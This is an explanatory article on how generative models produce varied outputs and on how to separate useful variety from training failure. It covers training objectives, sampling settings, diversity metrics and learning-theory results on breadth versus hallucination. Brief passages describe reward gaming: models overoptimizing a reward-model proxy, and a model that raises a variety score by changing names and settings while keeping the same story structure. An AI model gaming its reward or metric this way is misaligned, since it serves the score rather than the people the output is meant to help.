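# Telling useful output variety from training failure in generative models

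## How generative models learn and produce outputs

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, produce text, and image generators turn written descriptions into pictures. Both can produce different outputs for the same request, and *variety* means how much those outputs differ. *Quality* is separate from variety and means how well one output meets the standard of its task, including coherence and correctness. Ten different names for a new bakery are useful variety because all ten are valid outputs, meaning they are acceptable for the request, whether typical or not. If a model gives ten different answers to the same multiplication problem, its outputs also vary, but at least nine of them are wrong.

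A generative model's outputs vary because the model samples them from a probability distribution. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model learns this distribution. An unknown distribution, p_data, produced the training examples. The network's weights are numbers that define a second distribution, p_model, over possible outputs. Training adjusts the weights to bring p_model close to p_data, and each output is then a sample from p_model.

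The standard measure of closeness is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p_data ‖ p_model) = Σ p_data(x) · log [ p_data(x) / p_model(x) ]

Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the average log-probability that the model gives to real examples. The sum penalises missing a kind of real output much more than producing nonsense. If some kind of output occurs in the data and the model gives it zero probability, the sum is infinite, so training pushes the model to cover everything in the data. A model that matched the data perfectly, except for putting 1% of its probability on gibberish, would have a divergence of only about 0.01.

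A text model builds its output from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write as

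P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that softmax never returns an exact zero, so even unrealistic continuations get some probability. Holtzman and colleagues call these candidates the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together receive too much probability. The risk of sampling a bad token grows with the length of the output. If bad tokens hold 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and the model then generates every later token from text that includes the mistake.

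Many image generators work by diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to real images until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse this process. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, so that rough structure appears before fine detail. The network receives the written description as a list of numbers called a text embedding, which *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives as one example of a condition. Many systems then strengthen the description's influence with classifier-free guidance. The network makes one prediction with the description and one without, and the program combines them as *without* + ω · (*with* − *without*). At ω = 1, the description has its ordinary effect. Lai and colleagues note that when ω is above 1,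 the pictures follow the description more closely and typically vary less. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), the best current models use diffusion transformers and flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise toward an image.

### Training stages

Pretraining produces the *base model*. The network processes a huge text collection, and training raises the probability it gives to each actual next token, which is the forward KL objective again. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, then another 50 or 100 billion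 to extend the length of text they could handle. These three stages took about 47 of the 56 days spent on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The second stage deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base model had processed some assistant-style text before being trained as an assistant.

A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about Florida politics, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages, answered in two sentences and stopped.

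Those later stages are called *post-training*. Current recipes typically combine supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning (*WildTrace*, 2026). Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but changes the data to requests paired with good answers. The training loss usually counts only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to reply to requests without learning to predict them.

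Preference training optimises whole answers. In the classic version, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, π is the model being trained, π_ref is a frozen copy of π from the start of this training, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps π close to that copy. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains directly on the pairs of answers and skips the reward model.

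The KL term in preference training runs in the opposite direction from the one in pretraining. It heavily penalizes the tuned model for producing what the starting model would almost never produce, but only lightly for dropping things the starting model would produce. If a model dropped answers that made up half of its earlier probability and kept the rest in proportion, the penalty would be β log 2, or about 0.69β. Under the pretraining objective, dropping half of what the data contain makes the loss infinite. Preference training therefore leaves room for mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few of the many valid ones.

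Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a plain-language overview for engineers, reports that this kind of training raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a competition mathematics test from 15.6% to 77.9%. A reward for correctness alone gives ten distinct correct solutions the same score as one correct solution repeated ten times.

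### Sampling settings

Once training has fixed the weights, *sampling settings* decide how the program turns probabilities into a choice. *Temperature*, written T, divides every score before softmax:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σ exp(uⱼ / T)

Suppose a model has to continue "The soup was", and only three words are in play, with scores of 3, 2 and 0.

| Word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
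|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 3 | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| cold | 2 | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| loud | 0 | 3.5% | 12.2% |

Doubling the temperature T makes "cold" more likely, but it also more than triples the chance of "loud". A higher temperature therefore increases both useful variety and error. As T falls toward zero, the probability of "hot" approaches 1.

The other common settings remove the least probable tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens, so k = 2 removes "loud" at either temperature. Holtzman and colleagues observe that no fixed k suits every context, because some contexts have hundreds of reasonable next words and others have one or two. They proposed *top-p*, or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps only "hot" and "cold" at T = 1, where they cover about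 96% of the probability. At T = 2 they cover only 88%, so it keeps "loud" as well.

*Min-p*, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues introduced in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff at T = 1 is about 7%, which excludes "loud". At T = 2 the cutoff falls to 5.5% and "loud" is allowed again, so min-p doesn't solve the problem in this small case. It does better when one word dominates. For a sentence describing a rainbow as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, their model gave "light" a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 and 34.4% at T = 3. At the higher temperature, top-p still allowed "water" and "moisture", while min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight".

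Truncation has some theory behind it. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution. Choosing the threshold remains a matter of dispute. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) is a critical analysis of min-p, and *Min-k Sampling* (2026) faults top-k, top-p and min-p alike for their extreme sensitivity to temperature. (For top-k the soup example bears this out only in part, since the surviving words stay the same and only their shares move.)

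Users of some recent models have little control over sampling. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k.

### What a prompt does

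A language model computes P(y | x; θ), the probability of output y given context x and weights θ. Training changes θ. During generation θ stays frozen, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) puts it, and a prompt changes only x. There are formal mathematical results on how far a change in x can move the output for a given θ.

The effect can still be considerable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested the model by placing worked examples in the prompt, with no further training for the task. According to Türkoğlu's summary, the examples raised GPT-3's accuracy on a trivia test from 64.3% to 71.2%. The GPT-3 team left open whether prompt examples teach a model an unfamiliar task or help it recognise one it met in training. If they help it recognise a task, the prompt is a form of *elicitation*, which means getting a model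 to show an ability it already has.

The context also includes text the user didn't type. Chat software wraps each conversation in a template that marks who is speaking, and often puts a system prompt in front, with instructions from the developer that the user does not see. Lambert's example is an instruction to respond in the style of a pirate. The context also contains earlier turns, retrieved documents, and everything the model has generated so far.

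### Three senses of "off-distribution"

When people call an odd output "off-distribution", they may mean that it is rare in the training data, rare under the model, or not what the user expected. An output can easily fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) gives two strings that have probably never occurred in any sample of English. One is a sentence about a pond in a park filled to the brim with Diet Coke, and the other begins "Certain nak indicate liberationing". The first is good English, so a sound model should assign it a much higher probability than the second. Most long sentences are new, so an output's absence from the training data is not a sign of error.

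A sentence that is rare under a model may not be rare in the language, because the model's probabilities (p_model) may be wrong. To measure this error, LeBrun and colleagues trained a model on 1.5 million real sentences and treated its output as the language, which let them compute the true probabilities. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 other sentences. The new models underestimated the probability of valid sentences, most severely for rarer ones, and tended to overestimate the probability of sentences that the researchers had deliberately garbled. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. The models were small and from the GPT-2 generation, so the size of the error may not carry over to current systems.

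An output can surprise a user even when it is common in the training data and probable under the model. A user who asks a base model for the capital of France wants an answer, but the model may instead continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in web text.

The useful standard for judging a model is the data or behaviour it was meant to reproduce. In this stricter sense, an *off-distribution output* is one that would be very improbable under that standard. The Diet Coke sentence is not off-distribution, and the list of questions is off-distribution for an assistant but not for a base model.

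### Where an odd output can originate

An odd output can come from the training data and objective, the weights that training produced, the system that runs the model and samples from it, or the context.

If the objective is bad, the model may learn exactly what training rewarded. Lambert warns that a reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, and that optimizing it too hard produces answers that score well but read badly. The weights can also fall short when the data and objective are sound, as in the models LeBrun and colleagues studied, which gave garbled sentences too much probability. Both cases are *training failures* because the fault is in the weights, whether training rewarded the wrong thing or failed to teach the right one.

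A *serving fault* is an error in the software or hardware that runs a model whose weights are sound. Sampling settings can do similar damage without any such error. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Mistral 7B solved 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems at temperature 0.7 and none at 1.5, with the same weights. A temperature of 1.5 would make even a perfect model's outputs worse, because it distorts the distribution the model produces.

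The failures in an older demonstration are harder to attribute to either training or decoding. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, repeated the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling at temperature 1 produced cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor talking gibberish. The difference between the two outputs is due to the decoding method alone. But plain sampling doesn't distort the learned distribution, so the gibberish was already in that distribution, and top-p sampling only kept it from appearing.

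A well-functioning model can produce odd output because of its context. For example, if the system prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, its replies will seem strange to a user who cannot see the prompt. The model's own output also becomes part of its context. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of repeating it again, so a single slip can grow into a loop.

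A user who gets ten near-identical stories, or one bizarre sentence, sees only the output, not the process that produced it. This leaves two questions. The first is when variety is useful and when it is just error spread over many answers. The second arises when the user asks the model to do better and nothing improves. The failure may come from a defect in what the model learned, or a better prompt, another sampling setting or a repaired server might have fixed it.

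## Measuring variety and weighing it against quality

Researchers measure variety by drawing several outputs for the same request and comparing them. The metrics differ in what they count as a difference. For example, suppose a model is asked four times for a bakery name and suggests Golden Crust twice and Morning Loaf twice.

### Counting words

The simplest common metric, *distinct-n*, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

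distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The four names contain eight words, of which four are different, so distinct-1 is 0.5. The metric is cheap and needs no second model, but it depends on length. Common words recur, so a long text gets a lower score than a short one in the same style. The length-corrected form, *expectation-adjusted distinct* (EAD), divides by the number of different n-grams that random drawing would produce:

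EAD = N / ( V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C] )

N is the number of different n-grams in the output, C is the total number of n-grams in the output, and V is the number of n-grams available. If V is 1,000 words, 100 random draws give about 95 different words and 1,000 draws give about 632, so Distinct-1 would fall from 0.95 to 0.63 while EAD would stay at 1.

Neither score takes account of meaning. "The shop opens at nine" and "Doors open at 9 a.m." share only the word "at", so they look varied. The scores can also miss details that recur across stories. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that eleven words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara, appear in 88.3% of 20,000 stories from four models. A reader would notice the third lighthouse keeper called Elias, but the name accounts for only a few words in each story, so it hardly changes the ratio. Word variety can even rise while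 variety of meaning falls, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found for Olmo 3.

### Comparing meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. *Mean embedding distance* averages the gap over all pairs of n outputs:

D = [1 / n(n − 1)] · Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over i ≠ j

If Golden Crust and Morning Loaf had a cosine similarity of 0, the four suggestions would score 0.67, because the names differ completely in four of the six pairs and are identical in the other two. Paraphrases now score low, as they should. But the average doesn't show grouping. Four different names, each 0.67 from every other, would also score 0.67, and the user would have twice as many names to choose from.

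It also matters whether the distances are within one output or between outputs. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, gave 55 models the Divergent Association Task, a test of human creativity that asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible. The score is the result of the formula above, multiplied by 100. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but 39 of its 40 answers included the word "quasar". Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40 answers, even at a temperature of 2. The researchers also compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning increased the variety within each answer, raising the average score from 77.4 to 81.4, but it made the answers more alike, and the number of different words a model used across 40 answers fell from 296 to 97.

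Schapiro and colleagues checked two benchmarks and found that scores on this task did not significantly predict variety between answers on either. They also wrote a short program that starts with a random noun and repeatedly adds the noun farthest, on average, from those already chosen. The program scored 94.1, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for the language models, so a high score doesn't require what most people would call creativity.

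A third approach uses a classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI). Given two texts, the classifier predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A simple version of the metric gives each pair a value and averages over the P pairs:

NLI diversity = (1/P) · Σ s, where s = 1 for contradiction, 0 for neither, −1 for implication

Other versions use different weights or the classifier's confidence. The metric detects differences that embeddings tend to miss, such as the one between "The museum is open on Mondays" and "The museum is closed on Mondays". It works badly for fiction because two stories about different people in different towns neither imply nor contradict each other, so they score 0 however different they are. It can also give high scores to wrong answers. Ten different answers to one multiplication problem all contradict each other, so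 they get the maximum score.

The *Vendi score* turns similarities into an effective number of different outputs. It starts from a table K that holds the similarity of every pair, with 1 for identical outputs and 0 for unrelated ones. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

For the four bakery names, K has two 2 × 2 blocks of ones, one for each identical pair, and zeros elsewhere. After division by 4, each block has eigenvalues 1/2 and 0. The entropy is −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) = log 2, so the Vendi score is 2, which matches the number of distinct names a user would count. The four evenly spaced names, which had the same mean distance as the two pairs, score about 3.5.

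The Vendi score is reliable only if the similarities in K are accurate. If an embedding model places two versions of one joke far apart, they count as two jokes. The score also can't exceed the number of outputs drawn, so ten samples can't show more than ten kinds of answer.

### Precision and recall for images

These metrics compare outputs with each other. Image researchers often also have a large set of real images to compare the outputs with. *Precision* is the share of generated images that lie near a real one, and is used to measure quality. *Recall* is the share of real images that lie near a generated one, and is used to measure variety. If the real set covers all dog breeds, a generator that makes only flawless images of golden retrievers has high precision and low recall.

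In the usual version, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues introduced in 2019, a network turns every image into an embedding, and what counts as "near" depends on how closely the embeddings are spaced in that region. For precision, each real image gets a ball whose radius is the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour, and a generated image counts if it falls inside any ball. For recall, the real and generated images swap roles.

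Naeem and colleagues criticised this construction in 2020 because a single outlier can distort it. If four real images lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and k = 1, the first three get balls of radius 1, but the image at 10 gets a ball of radius 8, which stretches from 2 to 18. A generated image at 17 then counts as realistic although no real image is near it. For recall, the outliers are generated images. A few bizarre pictures can have huge balls that take in many real images, which raises recall. The metric was supposed to distinguish malformed output from variety, but in this case it counts malformed output as variety.

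Naeem and colleagues also found that precision and recall can fail to show a match between real and generated images even when both sets come from the same distribution. Their replacement for recall, *coverage*, draws balls around only the real images and counts how many of the balls contain a generated image. In 2025, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar ran simple sanity checks on the available metrics of this kind, including coverage, and concluded that all of them are flawed.

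### Variety among outputs that are good enough

Random tokens get nearly the highest possible score on most of the text metrics. They seldom repeat, so distinct-n is high, and EAD defines full variety as what random drawing would produce. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call such output "maximally diverse but utterly useless". They found a similar pattern with a real model. In their creative-writing tests, Llama 2 7B Chat, prompted with two worked examples, had the highest EAD score of any run, 99.5 out of 100, but the lowest score on their proposed metric, which takes quality into account.

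They call that metric *effective semantic diversity*. It counts differences in meaning, and only among outputs that pass a test of quality:

effective semantic diversity = number of different meanings among valid outputs / total number of outputs

The main experiment used computer programs because software can check whether they are valid and whether they differ in meaning, without a human or AI judge. The researchers adapted 108 competition problems into open-ended tasks. Each task described the input format (for instance, rows of four numbers) and let the model decide what the program should do with the input. Models wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without an error and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as having the same meaning if they returned the same results on all the tests. The models came from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families,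 including the Tülu versions, whose supervised and preference-trained checkpoints are both public.

On these tasks, preference-tuned models had higher effective semantic diversity than base models. The effect size was 1.29, meaning the gap was 1.29 times the typical spread of the scores. Models trained with reinforcement learning also scored higher than models with supervised fine-tuning alone (effect size 2.49), while direct preference optimization gave no significant gain over supervised fine-tuning. By mean embedding distance, however, the preference-tuned models were far less varied than the base models (effect size −2.29).

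Both results can hold because the preference-tuned models wrote many more valid programs. Suppose a base model writes 8 valid programs out of 32, all different, and a tuned model writes 28 valid ones that do 12 different things. The tuned model scores higher (12/32 = 0.375 against 8/32 = 0.25), even though it is the only one that repeats itself. Among valid programs alone, Shypula and colleagues found more repetition after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, with an effect size of −3.12. Preference tuning therefore narrowed the range of valid programs but increased their number, and with 32 samples the increase outweighed the narrowing. A user who can easily discard broken programs and keep sampling might still do better with the less reliable model.

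The validity test was lenient. A program that just returns the first number in the list passes, even if it was meant to do something else, and one that returns the second number counts as distinct. The metric shows that tuned models write more distinct programs that run, but not that they write more useful ones.

For creative writing, the team used 100 story prompts, and a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged both quality and similarity. Each pair of stories was scored by multiplying their two quality ratings by one minus their similarity. The paper reports a large advantage for preference tuning over supervised fine-tuning, with an effect size of 1.54, but the raw scores in its appendix don't fit well with that. Across twelve matched runs of the Tülu models, the versions with supervised fine-tuning and those with direct preference optimization both average 16.9. With a plain prompt, the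 Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 9.9, Tülu's preference-tuned version of it 18.1, and Meta's Instruct version 6.0. The evidence from stories is therefore weaker than the evidence from code, and the details of the training recipe seem to matter more than whether it included preference data.

The metric's pairwise form, which averages over pairs of programs, can also mislead anyone who reuses it, because the formula as printed counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote one working program 16 times and broken code 16 times would score 0.52, while a model that wrote the working program all 32 times would score 0. Shypula and colleagues used this form to compare valid programs with each other, so no working program was paired with a broken one.

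### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures what a user gains from asking a model the same question again. Its 1,100 prompts each have many acceptable answers. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. A model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1, without access to its earlier answers.

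A classifier then sorts the ten answers into groups. Two answers belong together if someone who had read one would gain nothing from the other, so a story with the same plot and new names is a repeat. The number of groups is the *distinct* score. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,000 pairs they had labelled by hand. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of 100 further pairs according to the main text, and 71% according to the appendix. Either figure is low enough that small differences in score between models mean little.

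The second score, *utility*, adds quality and a model of the user's patience:

utility = [(1 − p) / (1 − p^k)] · Σ p^(i−1) · newᵢ · uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The patience p, set at 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another answer. Ten different, flawless answers score 10, while one flawless answer repeated ten times scores 2.24.

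| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama 3.2 1B had the most distinct answers of the twenty models in the study but came fifteenth on utility, because many of its answers were poor. Gemma 2 2B came second on distinct answers and first on utility, so its variety was mostly useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored barely higher on utility than a model would by repeating one perfect answer.

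The leaderboard on NoveltyBench's website lists every distinct score exactly 1 higher than the paper does. An independent rerun from December 2025, documented on Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench* page, supports the paper. It gave GPT-4o mini a distinct score of 2.62, compared with 2.65 in the paper and 3.65 on the website.

The newest utility scores are in a table by Schapiro and colleagues, which covers models from 2025 or earlier. Qwen3 235B scores 3.89, Llama 4 Maverick 3.24 and Gemma 3 27B 2.26, well below its predecessor's 3.77. Gemma 2 2B still has the highest score. The table has no NoveltyBench scores for GPT-5 or the Claude 4 models, so it remains unclear whether the newer frontier models repeat themselves as much on these prompts.

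Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 handwritten prompts, and even this small group from one university gave more varied answers than most of the models. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid as the best car of 2023 in all five answers the paper prints, while the eight researchers each named a different car. When asked to roll a 20-sided die, GPT-4o gave 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Ten distinct answers out of ten is not always the right target, since ten rolls of a fair 20-sided die produce about eight different numbers on average.

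The scores describe only what happens when many people separately ask a model the same thing, not everything the model can produce. When Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models roughly matched the human group.

Within a model family, larger models usually gave fewer distinct answers. They did better when only the first answer counted, but their advantage shrank as the patience p rose. Shypula and colleagues found the opposite for effective semantic diversity, which was somewhat higher in larger models for both code and stories. The two studies used different tasks and different tests of sameness, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but together they don't support a general rule that larger models are less varied. The effect of size may also depend on the training method. *Annotations Mitigate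 Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning reduced variety more in larger models, and that a modified method made variety on NoveltyBench grow with size again.

### What the metrics miss in stories

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) points out that NoveltyBench prompts are simple and often produce short answers, which leaves little room for differences in structure. The paper therefore also tests on longer film synopses annotated for turning points, story arcs and emotional intensity.

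Outputs can share a structure even when their words and topics differ. A story about a beekeeper and a story about a submarine crew may have distant embeddings, yet both may open with the weather and move from grief to quiet hope. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 study of creative writing, measured two such patterns, a story's emotional arc and its type of opening. Models converged on a few arcs and openings even after training with methods meant to preserve variety. Researchers had judged those methods mainly by word counts and embeddings, which don't track either pattern. The study's preliminary explanation is that people have a slight, unstated preference for certain arcs and openings, which training exploits and amplifies.

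A serious problem with training a model to raise a variety score is that the model can change names, settings and phrasing while keeping the same story structure. Adding story arcs and openings to the metric would help until the model learned to raise the score while keeping some other feature fixed.

Some sameness doesn't show up in repeated answers to one prompt. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 32B models the beginnings of human stories from The New Yorker, writing workshops and a public website, and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. They measured how unevenly a text moves from one sentence to the next, since human writers tend to dwell on a subject and then jump. The continuations moved more evenly than the New Yorker originals. The human stories also differed in style between sources, but more than 90% of that difference disappeared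 in the fully trained model's continuations. Ten continuations of a single story could therefore look varied even if the model's style hardly changed with the kind of story it was given.

### When variety is worth having

Even a perfect metric would not determine how much variety a request calls for. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that whether variation is good or bad depends on the task's aim, and sorts tasks into four contexts, nicknamed by the four words of the title.

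| Context | Aim | Value of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Factual ("madness") | Correct facts and reasoning | Bad: differing answers mean that some are wrong |
| Interactional ("magic") | Usefulness to the person asking | Good: new ideas and a wider choice |
| Societal ("sin") | Fair representation of people | Good: sameness leaves groups out or stereotypes them |
| Safety ("heaven") | Keeping to limits however users phrase a request | Bad: any departure is a failure |

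The contexts have exceptions. The factual context restricts results but not wording, so ten programs can be written differently and all be correct. A question can also have two correct answers. The answer to "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" is Joe Biden until January 20 and Donald Trump afterwards. A person usually wants recommendations that match their tastes, but different people should get different ones. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues note that if the car question in NoveltyBench were put to one person repeatedly, they would name the same car each time, while a crowd would name many.

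Dhingra's main example is the question "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?", where factual, safety and interactional contexts apply at once. In Dhingra's view, a good answer is uniform in its facts and caution but varied in the options it offers. It should agree with established medicine, including on how drugs interact, consistently leave out dangerous doses, and offer a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy.

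That works because the aims apply to different parts of the answer. But the metrics miss the variety Dhingra wants here, which is within a single answer. A model that gave every patient the same complete and accurate list of treatments would get a distinct score of 1 on NoveltyBench and a utility of at most 2.24. A model that named only one treatment to each patient, a different one each time, could score far higher while serving every patient worse.

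The scheme has more trouble when two aims apply to the same part of an answer. Suppose users ask a model to describe a typical chief executive of a large American company. Most are men, so a man fits the factual aim better. But if every user gets a man, the model's output leaves out the women who hold the job, which counts as erasure under the societal aim. A target distribution might resolve this conflict, which asking for "more" or "less" variety doesn't. Across many users, the descriptions could match the actual proportions of men and women. Some people would still object that those proportions are unfair and that a model shouldn't reproduce them.

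A target distribution doesn't resolve the hardest version of the pain question. Doctors prescribe opioids for some severe pain, so a full range of options includes them, but a developer worried about addiction may want the model never to mention them. Both aims are clear, but the model can't satisfy both. Dhingra compares the contexts in pairs and finds that such tensions are inherent. For instance, making a model safer can reduce its creative range or its representation of different groups. The scheme identifies which aims conflict, but its two dimensions, the amount of variation and whether a context rewards it, don't rank the aims. Whoever deploys the model has to choose between them, and the same outputs can count as a success or a failure depending on that choice.

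## The case that lost variety is the price of reliability

A model asked to list edible wild mushrooms could name the five that every guidebook includes and always be right. If it tried to name every edible species, it would probably include a poisonous one eventually, because its training data don't show exactly which species are edible. More generally, a model learns from a finite sample of valid outputs and has to go beyond that sample to produce anything new. The further it goes, the more valid outputs it covers, but the more invalid ones it produces too. On this view, an assistant that gives only a few safe answers isn't defective, because even better training could not have given it both variety and reliability, and its developers chose reliability.

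### Generating without knowing the rule

The best support for this view comes from a line of theorems that began with *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), which treats learning as a game. An adversary and a learner both know a list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one language, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each string, the learner outputs a string that the adversary hasn't yet revealed. Nobody tells the learner whether its output is valid, meaning that it belongs to K. The learner succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs are valid.

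The learner often can't work out which language K is. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that doing so is impossible even for some simple lists, and Dana Angluin later determined exactly which lists make it possible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can still succeed for every countable list, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Their learner discards the candidates that the revealed strings rule out. Among the rest, it looks for languages contained in every surviving candidate earlier on the list. These languages form a chain, each contained in the one before, and K eventually joins the chain permanently. The learner always generates from the smallest language it has found in the chain, so its output eventually stays inside K. But that language may be what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a "thin" subset of K, and the learner can never determine when to stop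 moving to smaller languages. They compared this narrowing to mode collapse and asked whether it was avoidable.

To answer that, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, considered the whole set G of strings that a learner could output after training on a sample S. They defined two goals:

- *Consistency:* G ⊆ K \ S, so every possible output is valid and new.
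- *Breadth:* G ⊇ K \ S, so every valid new string is a possible output.

K \ S means the strings of K that are not in the sample. A learner achieves a goal if the probability of meeting it approaches 1 as the sample grows.

### An example with integers

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, use a list of languages that includes "all integers" and, for every integer i, "all integers from −i upward". Suppose the adversary has revealed 3, 0 and 7. The learner can safely output 8, because every language on the list that contains 7 also contains 8. It can keep outputting larger and larger integers forever without making an error or identifying K, but it will never output a negative number.

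A learner could try to cover more. The table compares three rules for choosing G.

| Possible outputs | If K is −5 and upward | If K is all integers |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen integers above the largest seen | Always valid, but may miss some smaller ones | Always valid, but misses infinitely many |
| Unseen integers above the smallest seen | Exactly right once −5 has appeared | Always valid, but misses infinitely many |
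| All unseen integers | Infinitely many errors | Exactly right |

No cleverer rule can be right in every case. Suppose the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. If K is "0 and upward", a learner with both consistency and breadth must eventually settle on exactly the unseen integers from 0 upward. When it does, the adversary reveals −1 and carries on with larger integers. K could now be "−1 and upward", so the learner must eventually settle on that, and then the adversary reveals −2. If this continues forever, every integer appears, so K is "all integers". But the learner has settled infinitely often on a set with a lowest member, each time missing infinitely many valid numbers.

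Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that the learner fails on this list even when its future outputs may include a finite number of invalid strings and the strings it has already produced count towards its coverage.

### Why breadth forces errors

Kalavasis and colleagues proved more generally that if K can't be identified from valid examples alone, no learner in a very broad class can achieve both consistency and breadth. Any such learner that achieves breadth must therefore hallucinate, meaning some of its possible outputs are invalid.

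Under Angluin's condition, a list allows identification if and only if every language on it has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that doesn't also fit into a smaller language on the list. "All integers" has no tell-tale because any finite set of integers has a smallest number, and if that number is −40, the set also fits "−40 and upward". Most lists that interest theorists fail the condition, including the list of all regular languages, which are the sets of strings that simple finite machines can recognise.

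The proof shows that a learner with both properties could be used to identify K, which is impossible for a list that fails Angluin's condition. After enough training, a string would be valid exactly when it was in the sample or among the learner's possible outputs. Anyone could then use the learner to label strings valid or invalid and pick the first language on the list that matched all the labels, which would eventually be K.

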